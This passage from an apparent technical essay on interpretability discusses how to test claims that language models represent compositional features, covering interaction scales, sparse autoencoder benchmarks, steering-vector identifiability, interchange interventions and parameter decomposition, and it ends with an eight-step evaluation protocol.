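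The scale can also hide an interaction. Log-odds of 3.5 correspond to a probability of 97%, so the interaction of 1.3 in log-odds shrinks and changes sign, to about −3 percentage points. Whether two effects add or multiply also depends partly on the scale, since the additive table becomes 1, 2.7, 3.3 and 9.0 in odds, and the last number is the product of the previous two.

If each change raises the output both alone and in combination with the other, the interaction can always be removed by stretching the output scale in some way. Stretching can't remove it if changing the shape from square to circle raises the output for red objects but lowers it for blue ones, as in a neuron that responds to red circles and blue squares. Such interactions are the strongest evidence that a model treats combinations differently from their parts. For other interactions, researchers should choose the scale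 in advance and report results on at least one other scale.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". It measures the difference in log-probability between two possible answers. It describes each activation as an overall average plus three vectors, one each for the repeated name, the other name and the order of the names.

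They tested this additive description in three ways:

- They replaced the activations with the description, to see whether it was sufficient for the task.
- They removed the description and kept only the average and whatever the description had missed, to see whether it was necessary.
- They edited one attribute at a time, to see whether the others stayed the same.

The researchers report that the description passed all three tests. When they tried a more flexible set of attributes, it approximated the same vectors in a different form. This is good evidence for additive structure, but they already knew which attributes to use from an earlier study of how GPT-2 solves this task.

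### Where does the interaction arise?

An interaction in the output doesn't show that the activation stores a combination, because later layers may create the interaction from separate parts, as they did in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

To find out, a researcher can apply the same formula to the activations from the four prompts. The result is a vector that is zero if the activations are additive. Subtracting this vector from the activation for the prompt with both changes makes the four activations exactly additive. The researcher then reruns the later layers.

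Suppose the interaction in the output was 1.3. If it falls to about zero after the subtraction, the model was using a combination stored at this layer. If it stays at 1.3, the later layers compute it from the parts. An intermediate value suggests both happen. Subtracting a random vector of the same length shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the activation. This test requires no dictionary, so its result can serve as a standard for judging one.

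### Is steering enough?

Some researchers think that steering with a feature, or deleting its direction from the activations, is enough to show whether the model uses it. Others reply that a direction only close to the true one would also pass these tests.

The toy factored representation shows why this matters for compositional features. The true direction for red is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a composed "red square" atom of length one is (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). Adding 1.41 times this atom to an activation raises the number for red by 1, the same as adding the true direction. A researcher measuring the model's outputs about colour can tell the two apart only by also checking whether its outputs about shape have changed. Steering can also succeed without the claimed structure, as in the PolySAE experiment, which added two atoms and left out their product.

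Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering can never identify a unique direction. Adding any direction that barely affects the output turns a steering vector into a different one with nearly the same effect. They tested this with five traits, such as politeness, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they added random directions at right angles to the steering vectors, the measured traits changed by an average of only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations.

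The argument is sound, but the experiments are less convincing. The added directions had length one. If a steering vector has length 10, adding such a direction turns it by less than 6 degrees, so a small change in behaviour is unsurprising. Another experiment compared vectors from two different extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were 123 degrees apart but had similar effects. This might mean many directions work, or that neither vector had much effect.

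Korznikov and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a causal test can be too easy. They used a benchmark that edits facts, for example by transferring latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model says Paris is in Japan but still says people there speak French. An ordinary SAE scored 0.72, and an SAE whose atoms had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions scored 0.73.

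These atoms were less random than they sound, because training could still improve them substantially. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the atoms could not move at all, the score was between 0.57 and 0.62. The ordinary SAE did better, but the random directions still reached most of its score. One likely reason is that the benchmark trains a filter to choose which latents to transfer, and 73,728 latents can be combined in many ways to produce a useful edit.

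The extreme case is an intervention that can use any map between activations and the proposed factors. Interchange interventions copy the supposed value of a variable from one run of a model to another and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. On the task with Mary and John, the paper's maps achieved 100% accuracy on language models with random weights.

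So an intervention is informative only if the researcher limits the form of the map beforehand. The edits to transformers trained on known processes met this condition because they relied on the assumption that each belief contributes separately and linearly. A successful steering experiment shows that a direction overlaps with something the model uses. To show that the model uses "red" and "square" separately, the researcher also has to measure what should not change.

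### Methods that take the later computation into account

Another approach is to include the model's computation when learning the dictionary. An end-to-end SAE, for example, is trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation, which helps it ignore patterns that don't affect the output. But the flat, additive and three-atom dictionaries for coloured shapes all produce the same reconstructions, and therefore the same output, so the choice between them again depends on the sparsity penalty. Transcoders have a similar problem, because latents for parts and latents for combinations can often predict a layer's output equally well.

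Gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activation, are more informative. They distinguish the two networks with identical activations in the earlier example. The neurons that read red and square separately have the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), while the neuron that fires only for red squares has the gradient (1, 0, 1, 0) for a red square and zero for everything else. But gradients miss the effects of larger changes. For a red circle, that neuron's gradient is zero, even though turning the circle into a square would activate it.

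Parameter decomposition works with the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one of several versions, L3D, which looks for directions in the weights by reconstructing gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights.

Parameter decomposition has recovered mechanisms that researchers planted in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that their method identifies such mechanisms better than its predecessor and is less sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed the 2026 version, report that the recovered mechanisms include some that span several dimensions and some that share neurons.

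SAEs have a mixed record of recovering planted features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered three directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The directions were active independently, so this experiment does not test whether SAEs find parts or their combinations.

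The best results on a real language model so far come from the 2026 version of parameter decomposition. It had 38,912 rank-one pieces available, used about 10,000 of them, and needed an average of 205 per token. Removing the pieces it marked as unnecessary raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

The method also handles cancellation well. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both has no effect. But the method also covers removing either one alone, which does have an effect, so it has to keep both.

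The method is still far from giving a complete account of the model. When an adversarial search chose which unnecessary pieces to remove, the output stayed fairly close to the original after 20 search steps, but not after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. They also found that some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated computations. The method balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did under the usual training objectives, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same objective.

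*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes decomposing only the mechanisms in larger models that process a chosen set of inputs. It notes that decomposing a frontier model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, without known mechanisms to guide the engineering. A useful intermediate step would be to embed the two networks that have identical activations in a larger network. A successful method should find separate pieces for "red" and "square" in one and a single piece for "red square" in the other.

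### A protocol for claims about compositional features

A paper that claims to have found compositional features in a model could follow these steps:

1. Before running the experiments, state which factors combine, whether they add or multiply, whether the claim concerns the activations or the later computation, and which output scale will measure it.
2. Report the same scores for an untrained dictionary, for the same network with random weights and for shuffled pairings.
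3. Compare flat, additive and product dictionaries with equal numbers of weights, active latents and training tokens. Include the factorized dictionary with its products switched off.
4. Withhold some combinations and report the errors on them. Run the method on synthetic data of similar size with known parts, to show that it could have succeeded.
5. Refit with new seeds and on halves of the data that contain different combinations, and report how many parts recur.
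6. Change each factor alone and then both together. Report all four outputs, as well as the effects on properties that should stay the same.
7. Remove the interaction vector from the activation and compare the effect with that of removing a random vector of the same length.
8. List every description that passes these tests, including those that divide the activations differently.
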